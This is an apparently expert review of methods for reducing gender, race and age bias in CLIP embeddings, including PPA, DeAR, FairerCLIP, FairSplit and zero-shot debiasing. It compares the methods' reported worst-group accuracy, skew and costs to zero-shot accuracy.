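Suppose that "blond" is at (1, 0, 0), "dark" is at (0, 1, 0), and the third number is positive for women and negative for men. Removing the hair-colour components from a photograph of a blond man at (0.7, 0.5, −0.5) leaves (0, 0, −0.5). A linear classifier trained on such embeddings can predict hair colour only from gender. Its loss corrects for how common each class is, because otherwise it could call everyone dark-haired. The trained classifier therefore labels women blond and men dark-haired.

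Real embeddings have hundreds of directions, and removing two of them leaves some information about hair. Zhu and colleagues therefore analysed a linear regression to see when the projection makes a classifier rely more on the shortcut. The weight on the shortcut changes from γ to

γ′ = γ + (rₛ · rₒ) / (rₛ · rₛ)

Here rₛ is the part of the shortcut feature that the remaining features can't predict, and rₒ is the corresponding part of the class information that the projection removed. The weight rises if rₛ and rₒ are positively correlated, as being a woman and having blond hair are in CelebA.

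**Probe.** PPA splits each class into the images that the biased classifier got right and those it got wrong. In the example above, the four resulting groups are blond women, blond men, dark-haired men and dark-haired women, although nobody has labelled anyone's gender. PPA then trains a linear probe to predict these groups instead of the two hair colours, with the loss

loss = −ln [ exp(h_g + κ · ln β_g) / Σₖ exp(hₖ + κ · ln βₖ) ]

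where h_g is the probe's score for the image's group g, β_g is that group's share of the training set, and κ sets the strength of the correction. On CelebA, κ is 1.

The correction puts small groups at a disadvantage during training. CelebA has 48 times as many dark-haired men as blond men, so the score for "blond man" must be ln 48, or about 3.9, higher than the score for "dark-haired man" for the two to tie. The probe learns to produce scores large enough to make up this difference. The correction is removed when the probe classifies new images, so the common groups no longer have an advantage.

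**Aggregate.** Finally, PPA adds together the weights for the two blond groups and does the same for the two dark-haired groups, which produces an ordinary linear probe with two classes. This also tends to cancel the effect of gender. If the weights for blond men combine "blond" with "male" and those for blond women combine "blond" with "female", their sum contains both genders. The sum for dark hair does too, so gender doesn't affect which hair color the probe predicts.

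This procedure does not in general give the best possible classifier when every group counts equally, although Zhu and colleagues argue that it does. The best rule adds the likelihoods of the image under each group of a class. PPA adds the scores, which are logarithms, so it multiplies those likelihoods instead. The two rules can disagree, so PPA is better understood as an approximation that keeps the classifier linear.

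The approximation works well on CelebA. Zhu and colleagues applied the same objective to three kinds of classifier on CLIP ResNet-50: a linear probe, an adapter for both image and text embeddings, and CoOp, which learns part of the class texts and leaves the image embeddings unchanged.

| Worst-group / average accuracy on CelebA, CLIP ResNet-50 | Ordinary training | PPA |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 11.9% / 94.7% | 91.1% / 92.1% |
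| Learned class texts (CoOp) | 35.0% / 94.8% | 90.0% / 92.2% |
| Adapter | 60.6% / 94.4% | 91.5% / 92.5% |

The choice of classifier changed worst-group accuracy by up to 49 points with ordinary training, but by only 1.5 points with PPA. On Waterbirds, the PPA probe reached 84.3%, about the same as Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapter and better than the PPA adapter (78.2%). A linear probe can therefore do well on Waterbirds too, and bad guesses about the groups probably explain much of DFR's poor result there. Zhu and colleagues checked how well each method identified the worst group in the Waterbirds training set. Zero-shot mistakes, which Zhang and Ré's method uses by default, identified 46% of that group, and only 16% of the flagged images belonged to it. PPA's biased classifier identified 80% of the group, and 44% of the images it flagged belonged to it.

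PPA works best when its parts are combined. On CelebA with ResNet-50, predicting groups without correcting for their size gave a worst-group accuracy of only 29.4%. With the correction but without the projection, it was 70.0%. The full method reached 91.1%, close to the probe's 91.5% with the true group labels.

For ViT-L/14, PPA raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 90.4%, compared with 84.6% for the contrastive adapter. Their average accuracies were similar (91.0% and 90.4%, respectively). The improvement over the contrastive adapter is clearer than for ResNet-50, where the difference was one point.

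Results from different papers should be compared with care, however. Zhu and colleagues report a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 55.0% for ResNet-50 on CelebA, while Zhang and Ré measured 74.0%. The class texts may explain this, since Zhang and Ré tried several templates and kept the one that worked best for the worst group. Zhu and colleagues also report only 80.0% for DFR with true group labels, almost ten points less than Zhang and Ré achieved with guessed groups, so the implementation of a method can matter as much as whether it has group labels.

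### When guessing the groups fails

Training without group labels can also fail badly. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, compared five ways of training linear classifiers on frozen features, including those of CLIP ViT-B/32. GroupDRO had the highest worst-group accuracy on CelebA, at 90.5%. It repeatedly increases the weight of whichever group has the highest loss, so it requires everyone's group label.

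AFR (automatic feature reweighting) doesn't use group labels. It trains an ordinary classifier, then retrains it with more weight on images for which the first version gave the correct class a low probability. On CLIP ViT-B/32 and two other Vision Transformers, AFR's worst-group accuracy was below 3%. The retrained classifier labelled about 86% of people blond, although only about 15% were, so one of the large groups had the lowest accuracy. Octadion and colleagues then tried four reweighting strengths and chose the best one on the test images, which gives AFR an unfair advantage. Its worst-group accuracy with CLIP still reached only 47.7%.

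An objective that gives more weight to mistakes must therefore also give that weight to the right people, in the right amount. PPA corrects for class size when identifying groups and for group size when training the probe, which may be why it avoids AFR's failure.

### Group labels for choosing the model

Zhang and Ré's method and PPA, both described as working without group labels, avoid them only for the training images. The researchers decided when to stop training and which settings to keep by measuring worst-group accuracy on separate validation images, which requires gender labels for those images on CelebA. Zhang and Ré also used these labels to choose the class texts and how to make preliminary predictions.

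They selected every method in this way, so the comparison is fair. However, a developer with no gender labels should expect worse results. Such a developer might select by average accuracy, which favours the ordinary probe.

PPA may depend less on this selection than other methods. In theory, its correction strength should be 1, and the best values in the experiments were between 0.9 and 1.2. Zhu and colleagues also tested it on BAR, a set of photographs of actions such as climbing and fishing. BAR has no validation set, so they used the last version from training, and PPA still had the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods tested. With ResNet-50, its lead over zero-shot classification was small (76.8% against 74.4%). BAR's groups are places rather than demographic groups, so PPA has yet to be tested on faces without any gender labels.

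Labels are also needed to check whether a method has worked. Worst-group accuracy covers only labelled groups, so a classifier that is equally accurate for CelebA's blond men and blond women could still be less accurate for one race. CelebA is the only image dataset that tests a protected attribute in Zhang and Ré's or Zhu and colleagues' experiments, so their evidence about demographic bias is limited to hair-colour classification and binary gender.

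### Where ordinary adapters did better

Robust training doesn't always help. Zhang and Ré tested CLIP ResNet-50 on seven image datasets, and the ordinary adapter had higher worst-group accuracy than the contrastive adapter on five. On Living-17, the ordinary adapter reached 70.7% and the contrastive adapter 62.0%. On CIFAR-10.02, which combines images of everyday objects and animals from two sources, the ordinary adapter reached 68.8% and the contrastive adapter 60.7%. With ViT-L/14, even the ordinary linear probe beat the contrastive adapter on both datasets.

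Zhang and Ré attribute this to the training data. Contrastive adapting did better when a class was correlated with a misleading feature, and ordinary adapters did better when the groups were balanced. Balance can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10.02 has classes with about ten times as many images from one source as from the other. A more likely reason is that the same source dominates across the classes, so an image's source hardly helps to predict its class, and ordinary training has no shortcut to learn. In CelebA, by contrast, gender helps to predict hair colour.

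Before choosing a robust objective, a developer can check whether the protected attribute predicts the class in the training data. If it doesn't, ordinary training may work better for every group.

### Equal accuracy and reliable uncertainty

A classifier can also return a set of labels instead of one, such as both "blond" and "dark" when it is uncertain. Developers usually choose the threshold for including a label so that the set contains the correct one for, say, 90% of images. Octadion and colleagues found that the sets can miss this target for the worst group even when they meet it on average. For an ordinary probe on CLIP ViT-B/32, with CelebA images resampled so that half the people were blond, sets built with one shared threshold contained the correct label for only 82.2% of images in the worst group. Using a separate threshold for each group raised this to 88.6% without retraining.

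With separate thresholds, the training method changed worst-group coverage by only 0.3 points. Robust training still seemed to make the prediction sets more useful, because they included both labels less often. The worst group's sets averaged 1.17 labels with the ordinary probe and 1.07 with the best robust method.

Using a separate threshold for each gender requires gender labels. A probe can predict them, but Octadion and colleagues warn against using these predictions in decisions about individuals, because they assign a sensitive label to people who never disclosed it. Classifiers trained with PPA or contrastive adapting don't need gender labels for new images.

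### Small changes inside the encoder

Probes and adapters work on the finished embedding. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) changes the encoder itself, but only slightly. It keeps a weight matrix θ₀ fixed and adds the product of two much smaller trained matrices:

θ = θ₀ + A · B

Sukumaran, Romero-Sorian and colleagues (2024), in *FairLoRA*, add a penalty to the training loss L for differences between groups:

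total loss = L + λ · Σ_g (L_g − L̄)²

where L_g is the average loss for group g, L̄ is the mean of these group losses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the methods above, this one pays no special attention to the worst group. A group that does unusually well adds to the penalty just as one that does badly does.

The improvements for CLIP ViT-B/32 were small. On GeoDE, a set of photographs of objects from six world regions, the penalty raised the lowest true-positive rate of any class from 83.7% to 86.5% and accuracy from 97.4% to 97.6%. On Waterbirds, the lowest rate rose from 74.1% to 76.3%, and accuracy hardly changed. The penalty mainly evened out the loss between classes, such as land birds and water birds. Sukumaran and colleagues didn't test FairLoRA on faces. FairLoRA also requires access to the encoder's weights, so someone who has only the stored embeddings can't use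 it.

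## Adapters trained to remove demographic information

Contrastive adapting and PPA leave gender in the embedding and train the classifier not to rely on it. Other adapters try to take gender, race or age out of the embedding altogether. The appeal is that a developer could train such an adapter once, without knowing what people will later do with the embeddings. The case for it rests on three premises:

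1. If an embedding doesn't reveal an attribute, no prediction made from it can depend on that attribute.
2. A small network can remove the attribute from the embedding.
3. Everything else in the embedding survives the removal.

The premise about predictions is mathematically true if "doesn't reveal" means that the embeddings have exactly the same distribution in every group, because anything calculated from them then does too. Every classifier that uses them therefore has a demographic parity difference of zero, whatever classes its user chooses. This would solve a problem that OpenAI's audit exposed, which is that a bias can return when someone uses a label nobody tested.

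That guarantee doesn't hold if an embedding keeps even a little demographic information. In the earlier example of invented photographs, the first number is 0.6 for men and −0.6 for women, and the second shows whether they wear glasses. The text "a smart person" had a cosine of 1.0 with men with glasses and 0.28 with women with glasses. If an adapter sets the first number to zero, both cosines become 0.8. If it only shrinks the first number to a tenth, they become 0.84 and 0.75. Most of the difference is gone, but the men still rank first, and the sign of the first number still reveals everyone's gender. A linear probe trained on these embeddings could undo the correction by giving that number ten times the weight.

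### How DeAR works

DeAR adds a linear correction R(u) to the embedding u, which gives a new embedding u*. To find the correction, Seth and colleagues first train a classifier to predict race, gender and age group from the embeddings of FairFace's 86,700 training images. It is a small network with one shared layer and a separate branch for each attribute. They then freeze this classifier and train R to make it fail, with the loss

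loss = ‖u* − u‖ + Σₐ max(pₐ) − 0.0001 · Σₐ CEₐ

The sums run over race, gender and age, and pₐ is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the possible labels.

The reconstruction term, ‖u* − u‖, is the distance between the corrected and the original embedding. It keeps the correction small so that CLIP can still do its other tasks. CEₐ is the cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. Subtracting it trains R to make the classifier wrong.

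The entropy term, max(pₐ), prevents R from making the classifier wrong by simply swapping the genders it predicts. If the classifier assigns a 95% probability to "woman" for each man and to "man" for each woman, it is always wrong, but reversing its answers still reveals everyone's gender. The entropy term is the probability of the classifier's top guess, which is 0.95 after this swap and 0.5 when the classifier assigns two genders equal probability. The cross-entropy term has such a small weight that the swap lowers the loss by only 0.0003 through it, so R removes gender information mainly because of the entropy term.

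Freezing the classifier makes training easier but also less demanding, since R has to fool only one classifier that never changes. Berg and colleagues, who debias CLIP by adding learned tokens to the text prompts, train the classifier at the same time as the tokens. Seth and colleagues tried training the classifier alongside R, but the training didn't converge, and the skew was much worse.

The linearity of R is a more fundamental reason to doubt that DeAR removes the attributes. The correction multiplies the embedding by a matrix, and unless that matrix maps some direction to zero, inverting it recovers the original embedding. So in principle, a new linear probe trained on the corrected embeddings could predict gender as well as before. Seth and colleagues support their claim with two-dimensional plots in which the groups overlap more after the correction. A stricter test would be to train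 a new classifier on the corrected embeddings and measure how well it predicts the attributes.

They also offer evidence that a linear layer can isolate gender. They took 10,000 random pairs of a woman's and a man's photograph from FairFace and fitted a linear function that maps the difference between the two image embeddings to the difference between the text embeddings of "photo of a woman" and "photo of a man". The relative error on new pairs was below one in a million. But the text difference is the same for every pair, so a function with a constant term could predict it perfectly without using the photographs. The low error is therefore little evidence of how CLIP stores gender.

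### DeAR's effect on skew and accuracy

DeAR makes image search more even, whether or not it removes the attributes. Seth and colleagues tested it with flattering captions, such as "photo of a smart engineer", and unflattering ones. They calculated MaxSkew over all images whose cosine similarity with the caption is at least 0.1, and separately over the k best matches. Their skew tables label the model only as "CLIP", presumably the ViT-B/32 version in their main accuracy results.

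With the cosine threshold and flattering captions, MaxSkew for gender on FairFace fell from 0.29 to 0.19. The favoured gender had been over-represented by about a third, and afterwards by about a fifth. With unflattering captions it hardly changed (0.22 to 0.21). On PATA, the figure for gender and flattering captions fell from 0.09 to 0.07, and the one for race stayed at 0.16. The reductions are larger among the top matches:

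| MaxSkew@k, before → after DeAR | FairFace, k = 1,000 | PATA, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, flattering captions | 0.29 → 0.17 | 0.13 → 0.10 |
| Gender, unflattering captions | 0.36 → 0.14 | 0.25 → 0.23 |
| Race, flattering captions | 0.55 → 0.40 | 0.26 → 0.23 |
| Race, unflattering captions | 0.84 → 0.62 | 0.69 → 0.64 |
| Age, flattering captions | 0.48 → 0.14 | 0.10 → 0.08 |
| Age, unflattering captions | 0.71 → 0.38 | 0.16 → 0.12 |

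Every figure improved, by 26% to 71% on FairFace, on which the adapter was trained, and by 7% to 25% on PATA. But MaxSkew covers only the most favoured group. For race and unflattering captions on FairFace, the matching measure for the least favoured group moved further from zero, from −5.12 to −6.28. The results also depend on the encoder. With ViT-L/14 on PATA, DeAR worsened the age skew for both flattering captions (from 0.16 to 0.18) and unflattering ones (from 0.23 to 0.29).

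The premise that everything else survives holds only roughly. ImageNet accuracy fell from 58.08% to 55.84% for ViT-B/32 and from 63.64% to 61.36% for ViT-B/16. For ViT-L/14 it fell from 71.22% to 66.43%. (The paper prints this last drop as 2.24 points, but its own figures make it 4.79.)

DeAR reduces accuracy more on images of people. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the error rate for the class "man" rose from 45% to 71%, and only classes of people got worse. Seth and colleagues take this as proof that the method works. It does suggest that DeAR weakens gender information in the embedding, but it also makes the embedding less useful for finding pictures of men. On FER2013, a test of recognising emotions from faces, ViT-B/32's accuracy fell from 43.83% to 39.60%, nearly twice the drop on ImageNet. Facial expression isn't a protected attribute, so DeAR probably removes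 more information about faces than the three attributes it targets.

Seth and colleagues also trained a separate correction for each attribute and applied them one after another, which did far more harm than the joint version. The race skew was about the same (0.161, against 0.167 for the joint version), but ImageNet accuracy fell to 44.43%. This is probably because each correction adds its own error, and the later ones act on embeddings that the earlier ones have already moved.

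### FairerCLIP and its measure of dependence

Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024), in *FairerCLIP*, do without an opponent. They measure directly how much the new embedding Z depends on the protected attribute S:

Dep(Z, S) = Σⱼ Σ_β Cov(Zⱼ, β(S))²

Zⱼ is the j-th number in the new embedding, β ranges over a set of functions of the attribute, and Cov is the covariance, which is zero when two quantities have no linear relationship.

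The dependence measure defined by Dehdashtian and colleagues compares only group averages, so a value of zero doesn't imply independence, although they write that it does. For example, suppose an embedding is a single number, and men are coded as 1 and women as 0. If the embedding is 0.8 and 0.4 for two men and 0.2 and −0.2 for two women, the averages are 0.6 and 0, the covariance is 0.15 and its square is 0.0225. If the men have 0.9 and −0.3 and the women 0.4 and 0.2, both averages are 0.3 and the covariance is zero. But the highest and lowest numbers both belong to men, so the embedding still contains information about gender, and search results may not be balanced.

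FairerCLIP learns one function for images and one for texts. It chooses them to maximise

Dep(Z_I, Y) + Dep(Z_T, Y) − τ · [Dep(Z_I, S) + Dep(Z_T, S)] + τ_z · Dep(Z_I, Z_T)

Z_I and Z_T are the new image and text embeddings, and Y is the class to predict. The objective rewards information about the class, penalises information about the attribute, and keeps the image and text embeddings aligned. DeAR does not change the text embeddings. This may reduce its performance, because Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, trace losses in performance to debiasing images and texts unevenly.

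The image and text functions are kernel functions, which compare an embedding with many reference points using a bell-shaped similarity. This lets them transform the embedding space nonlinearly, which DeAR's linear layer can't do. Training alternates between the two functions, fixing one and finding the best version of the other by solving an eigenvalue problem. This problem can be solved directly, so training needs no gradient descent.

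If the training images have no labels, FairerCLIP starts from CLIP's zero-shot predictions of class and gender. It updates the class predictions after every round but keeps the initial gender predictions, because each round leaves less information about gender in the embeddings.

In the experiments, FairerCLIP's new embedding has one number fewer than there are classes, so for blond against not blond it reduces several hundred numbers to one. That single number can't preserve all the non-demographic information in the original embedding, and the method isn't designed to preserve it. The result is closer to a trained classifier than to a general-purpose embedding with demographic information removed.

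### How FairerCLIP compares with contrastive adapters

Dehdashtian and colleagues tested both methods on CelebA with gender as the protected attribute. The table gives the results with the true classes available for training. For high cheekbones, the gap is the difference in true-positive rates between men and women.

| CelebA | Blond hair: worst-group / average accuracy | High cheekbones: accuracy / gap |
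|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary linear probe | 13.1% / 94.8% | 84.8% / 19.0 points |
| ResNet-50, contrastive adapter | 88.4% / 90.8% | 84.2% / 1.0 |
| ResNet-50, FairerCLIP | 81.5% / 85.0% | 83.4% / 0.02 |
| ViT-L/14, ordinary linear probe | 30.4% / 94.6% | 84.8% / 14.0 points |
| ViT-L/14, contrastive adapter | 83.9% / 90.4% | 83.6% / 6.3 |
| ViT-L/14, FairerCLIP | 85.2% / 87.8% | 83.8% / 0.005 |

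On blond hair, the contrastive adapter is clearly better with ResNet-50. With ViT-L/14, the worst-group difference of 1.3 points is smaller than FairerCLIP's variation between runs (2.3 points), and FairerCLIP has the lower average. Dehdashtian and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50's embeddings contain less information about the class, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the contrastive adapter used the same embeddings.

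FairerCLIP does better on high cheekbones, but its gaps of 0.02 and 0.005 are too small to measure reliably on CelebA. The test set has just under 20,000 images, so chance alone would shift the gap by half a point or more from one set of test images to the next. FairerCLIP's advantage over the contrastive adapter is convincing for ViT-L/14 (6.3 points) and slight for ResNet-50 (1.0 point).

The penalty on gender information accounts for much of FairerCLIP's effect on blond-hair classification. Without it, worst-group accuracy with ViT-L/14 was 72.2% instead of 86.7%. But as Dehdashtian and colleagues increased the penalty's weight, τ, worst-group accuracy first rose and then fell.

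FairerCLIP also reduced skew on FairFace, where it was trained without class labels. With ViT-B/32, MaxSkew@1000 fell from 0.206 to 0.097 for gender and from 0.743 to 0.408 for race. A method that changes only the text embeddings did almost as well for gender (0.102), but for race it lowered MaxSkew@1000 only to 0.638.

FairerCLIP's advantage is clearest when training data are scarce. One test used only 298 portraits from the Chicago Face Database to train each method to predict whether raters had found a face more attractive than average. FairerCLIP had an accuracy gap of 21.8 points, compared with 53.7 for the contrastive adapter. That is a large improvement, but the remaining gap is still wide, and the estimates are rough because the test set had only about 240 images divided into four groups. On CelebA, FairerCLIP's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 83.9% with a quarter of the training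 images, and to 73.9% with a twentieth.

FairerCLIP also trains quickly. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, training took 222 seconds, compared with 1,924 for an ordinary adapter, 2,437 for an ordinary linear probe and 20,602 (nearly six hours) for the contrastive adapter. FairerCLIP's output serves only one task, so it has to be retrained for each new one, but retraining takes little time.

### A linear probe loses gender, a neural network finds it

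In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) train a small network that turns the frozen embedding into 256 numbers and divides these into two sets. The classifier uses only one set, the "Fair Space". The other, the "Sensitive Space", is meant to hold gender information. They also ran the stricter test of how thoroughly their method removes an attribute.

To divide the numbers, FairSplit calculates for each one

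b = V_group / (V_class + V_group)

V_class is how much the number varies among people of the same class, and V_group how much it varies among people of the same gender. If people of the same class have similar values but people of the same gender don't, b is above 0.5 and the number goes into the Fair Space. A penalty then reduces the remaining dependence between the Fair Space and gender. It uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) with a kernel that makes it zero only if the two are fully independent. Unlike FairerCLIP's measure, it can therefore detect differences between genders even when their averages are equal.

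Shkabrii and colleagues trained FairSplit on frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings of CelebA for four tasks: smiling, youth, high cheekbones and wavy hair. They then trained new classifiers to predict gender, where guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Classifier trained to predict gender | All 256 numbers | Fair Space only |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 99% | 50–64% |
| Neural network with two hidden layers | – | 89–97% |

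By the linear test, gender is largely gone. By the non-linear test, it is nearly all still there.

An adapter that pushes the group averages together can leave the attribute in a pattern that a linear probe misses. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with half the men at (0.5, 0.5) and half at (−0.5, −0.5), and the women at (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Men and women have the same average on both numbers, so a linear probe gains nothing by weighting either number. But the product of the two numbers is positive for every man and negative for every woman, and a small neural network can learn to use it.

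The result is strong evidence against the premise that a small network can remove the attribute. FairSplit's penalty can in theory detect any kind of dependence, but gender was still easy to recover. DeAR has only a single linear layer, so it is even less able to remove such dependence. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) argues that bias isn't confined to individual coordinates of the embedding. Removing several directions is more thorough than removing one, but the removal is still linear.

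Shkabrii and colleagues answer that predictions can become fairer without removing all demographic information. They trained the Fair Space to predict high cheekbones and froze it, then trained a new linear classifier on it to predict whether a person is young, without using gender labels. FairSplit reduced the demographic parity difference from 21 points to 9, even though a neural network could still predict gender from the same Fair Space with 97% accuracy. Average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranks the images, fell from 96.5% to 93.1%.

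A proof supports the result for linear classifiers by showing that the difference between the groups' average scores can't exceed a limit that shrinks with the linear dependence between the Fair Space and gender. A zero-shot classifier is also linear, apart from scaling embeddings to length one, so removing linear dependence helps a lot in CLIP's most common use. But the proof covers average scores, not the predictions made by applying a threshold to them. For wavy hair, the parity difference fell only from 35 points to 27, even though a linear probe could predict gender only 64% of the time.

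For non-linear classifiers, the only evidence is experimental. Shkabrii and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a non-linear one in a ResNet-18 (not a CLIP model) that predicts whether CelebA's annotators called a person attractive. FairSplit reduced the parity difference from 54 to 23 points, compared with 53 to 18 for the linear version. But they trained the classifier and the Fair Space together, so the penalty could adapt to the classifier. There is no such protection when someone downloads finished embeddings and trains a neural network on them. If gender helps to predict the labels, the network may well learn to recover it.

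### Equal embeddings, unequal errors

Even perfect removal of demographic information would equalise only how often each group receives a given prediction, not how often the prediction is right. Suppose half the men and half the women in a test set have a disease, and a classifier labels half of each group ill. Its demographic parity difference is zero. But if it is right 95% of the time for women and 50% of the time for men, which is no better than chance, its true-positive rates are also 95% and 50%. This can happen even when the classifier's inputs have exactly the same distribution for both genders, because that distribution contains no information about which people are ill.

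Removal also forces errors when a trait is more common in one group, as in the earlier example with rates of 60% and 30%. Shkabrii and colleagues cite a general bound by Zhao and Gordon:

error rate in group a + error rate in group b ≥ Δπ − ΔDP

Δπ is the difference in how common the trait is in the two groups, and ΔDP is the demographic parity difference. With perfect parity, the two error rates in that example must add up to at least 30%, however good the embedding is.

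Shkabrii and colleagues measured this drop in performance on frozen CLIP ViT-L/14. They resampled CelebA so that the share of smiling people differed between men and women by 5 to 45 percentage points, and kept everything else the same. When the shares differed by 5 points, FairSplit cut the parity difference from 4.0 to 0.7 points and lowered average precision by 0.9 points. When they differed by 45 points, it cut the parity difference from 45.7 to 20.3 points and lowered average precision by 6.7 points.

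Supporters of removal can reply that this loss of accuracy is sometimes desirable. If annotators called women attractive more often than men, a classifier that reproduces their labels perfectly also reproduces their bias, so disagreeing with a label isn't necessarily a mistake. This argument is weaker when the labels record facts, such as whether a patient has heart failure. Heart failure is more common in older patients, so a hospital gains nothing from an adapter that makes a classifier find it equally often in young and old patients.

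Error rates can still become more equal in practice. In the test on youth with CLIP ViT-L/14, the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates added up to 23.6 points without FairSplit and 4.8 with it. Shkabrii and colleagues point out that their proof doesn't cover these gaps, so a user has to check them for each task. Checking matters because in Askari and Golnari's X-ray experiment, erasing age helped younger patients but hurt the oldest.

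In theory, an adapter could avoid this problem by hiding only the information about gender that the true class doesn't already reveal. Among ill people, the embeddings of men and women would then have the same distribution, and likewise among healthy people. Every classifier built on these embeddings would have an equalized odds difference of zero, and a perfect classifier would remain possible. But the adapter's developer would have to know the class, and thus the task, in advance.

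### One adapter for every task, or one for each?

DeAR produces a single corrected embedding for all uses, whereas FairerCLIP learns a new one for each task. Jang, Jung and Wang (2025), in *Target Bias Is All You Need*, argue against tying the correction to a task because CLIP is valuable for its wide range of uses. They add that methods trained for one task overfit to it and need labels for sensitive attributes, which regulations can restrict.

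Their alternative, ZSDebias, uses no labels. They had GPT-3.5 write a list of 72 gendered words, from "gentleman" to "stepdaughter", and then put these into phrases such as "Portrait of a man". They also gathered about 26,000 unlabelled pictures of people from UTKFace, LFW and FACET (whose terms forbid training on it). Small networks then split each image embedding into a "bias" part and a "neutral" part, using the similarities between the images and the gendered phrases to guide what goes into the bias part.

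Ignoring the task seems to limit how much an adapter can improve worst-group accuracy. In Jang and colleagues' own comparison on Waterbirds, reported in the paper's supplementary material, ZSDebias raised worst-group accuracy over zero-shot classification from 32% to 50% with ResNet-50 and from 45% to 67% with ViT-L/14. Contrastive adapters, which train on labelled birds, reached 80% and 85%. The shortcut in Waterbirds is the background rather than a protected attribute, but the reason for the difference should apply to people too. ZSDebias can only weaken the evidence for the bias, while a method trained with class labels can make the classes easier to recognise.

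Without information about the task, an adapter also can't separate harmful uses of gender from wanted ones. In *SANER*, Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that earlier debiasing methods lose gender or age information even when the input states it. Someone who searches for "a photo of a female doctor" wants the model to use gender, but someone who searches for "a photo of a doctor" may not. An image adapter can't serve both searches, because it corrects each photograph before anyone has typed a query. SANER instead changes text embeddings, and only for descriptions that don't mention the attribute. This leaves the image embeddings unchanged for searches that specify women or men, but it doesn't help a linear probe, which never uses the text encoder.

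## What debiasing costs in zero-shot accuracy

DeAR applies one correction to every image, and Seth and colleagues found that this lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by two to five percentage points. Many later papers report that their own method costs almost no accuracy. That can mean three different things:

- **Same-task accuracy:** the classifier is still accurate on the task whose bias the developer wanted to correct, such as recognising blond hair.
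- **General zero-shot accuracy:** CLIP is still accurate on unrelated tasks, such as telling car models apart, even when every image passes through the adapter.
- **An untouched original:** the developer uses the adapter for one task and the uncorrected embeddings for everything else, so nothing else can get worse.

Because the encoder is frozen, anyone can keep the uncorrected embeddings and run the adapter only for the face task. No experiment is needed to show that the original embeddings are unchanged. This works with any adapter, including DeAR, and is a perfectly good solution for a company with one known task. But it gives up the main attraction of removal, which is that one corrected embedding serves every use. Someone also has to decide for each query whether to switch the adapter on.

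An adapter's high accuracy on the task it was trained for doesn't imply high accuracy on other tasks. Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapter had higher average accuracy than zero-shot CLIP on CelebA hair colour, but it was trained on images labelled with hair colour. That result doesn't show how accurately CLIP would classify ImageNet photographs with the same adapter.

### Where the loss comes from

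Correcting only the images can break their match with the texts. Suppose embeddings have three numbers, for gender (negative for women), nursing and medicine. The values are invented:

- text "a photo of a nurse": (−0.6, 0.8, 0)
- text "a photo of a doctor": (0, 0, 1)
- photograph of a female nurse: (−0.6, 0.6, 0.53)

The photograph has a cosine of 0.84 with the nurse text and 0.53 with the doctor text, so CLIP correctly labels it "nurse". If an adapter sets the photograph's first number to zero, the cosines become 0.60 and 0.66, and CLIP labels it "doctor". This happens because part of the nurse text still lies along the gender direction, where the adapted photographs are all zero. Setting the first number to zero in the texts as well restores the correct label. The nurse text becomes (0, 1, 0) after rescaling, and the cosines are 0.75 and 0.66.

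Correcting both sides doesn't help when the query specifies the attribute. A text such as "a photo of a woman" might lie at (−1, 0, 0), and the correction would reduce it to zero. Hirota and colleagues measured this loss in Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses a CLIP text encoder. Given prompts such as "a photo of a female doctor", the original model always produced the requested gender. After they projected gender out of the text embeddings, it did so for only 58% of the requests for women and 79% of those for men. With SANER, which is designed to change only gender-neutral descriptions, it produced the requested gender every time.

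Other methods try to switch the correction off when it would do harm. *BendVLM* (2024) suggests skipping it for any query that names the attribute. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a uniform correction also distorts queries that have little to do with bias, and corrects only the sensitive ones.

A correction can also remove more than its target, because different attributes share directions in the embedding. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* tests this with CLIP ViT-B/32 on FairFace. The method repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict an attribute and removes the directions it uses. New linear probes then try to predict all three attributes from what is left:

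| Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Race accuracy | Age accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 5 for gender | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| 10 for gender | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| 5 for race | 94.7% | 27.5% | 59.9% |
| 10 for race | 68.3% | 19.1% | 47.5% |
| 5 for age | 94.0% | 69.6% | 30.0% |
| 10 for age | 55.5% | 30.8% | 29.6% |

Removing gender information hardly affects information about race and age. But removing ten directions for race or age also removes a lot of gender information, and presumably information users want to keep, such as facial expression.

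Removing five directions reduced same-task accuracy only slightly. CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy at assigning people in FACET to occupations fell from 52.2% to 51.3%, while DeAR lowered it to 50.1%. The standard deviations were about half a point, so the smaller drop could be partly due to chance.

### Dropping numbers or removing directions

Ali and colleagues tested general zero-shot accuracy in 2023 by correcting CLIP with FairFace and then giving it tasks that have nothing to do with faces. One of their methods was CLIP-clip. It ranks the 512 numbers in the embedding by how much each reveals about gender, then drops the most revealing ones from both images and texts. They compared it with fair PCA, which removes directions instead of individual numbers. These are the results for CLIP ViT-B/16 with gender as the protected attribute:

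| Zero-shot accuracy | Original | CLIP-clip, 400 numbers kept | CLIP-clip, 256 kept | Fair PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.8% | 55.4% | 40.3% | 63.8% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 87.0% | 85.1% | 76.6% | 87.1% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 65.6% | 59.7% | 50.2% | 65.3% |

The embedding dimensions that encode gender evidently also help distinguish car models. Some of the accuracy loss may come from having fewer dimensions, whatever they encode. Fair PCA avoids most of this loss because, with two genders, it only has to remove one direction out of 512. For FairFace's seven race groups it has to remove up to six, and ImageNet accuracy still fell only slightly, to 63.5%.

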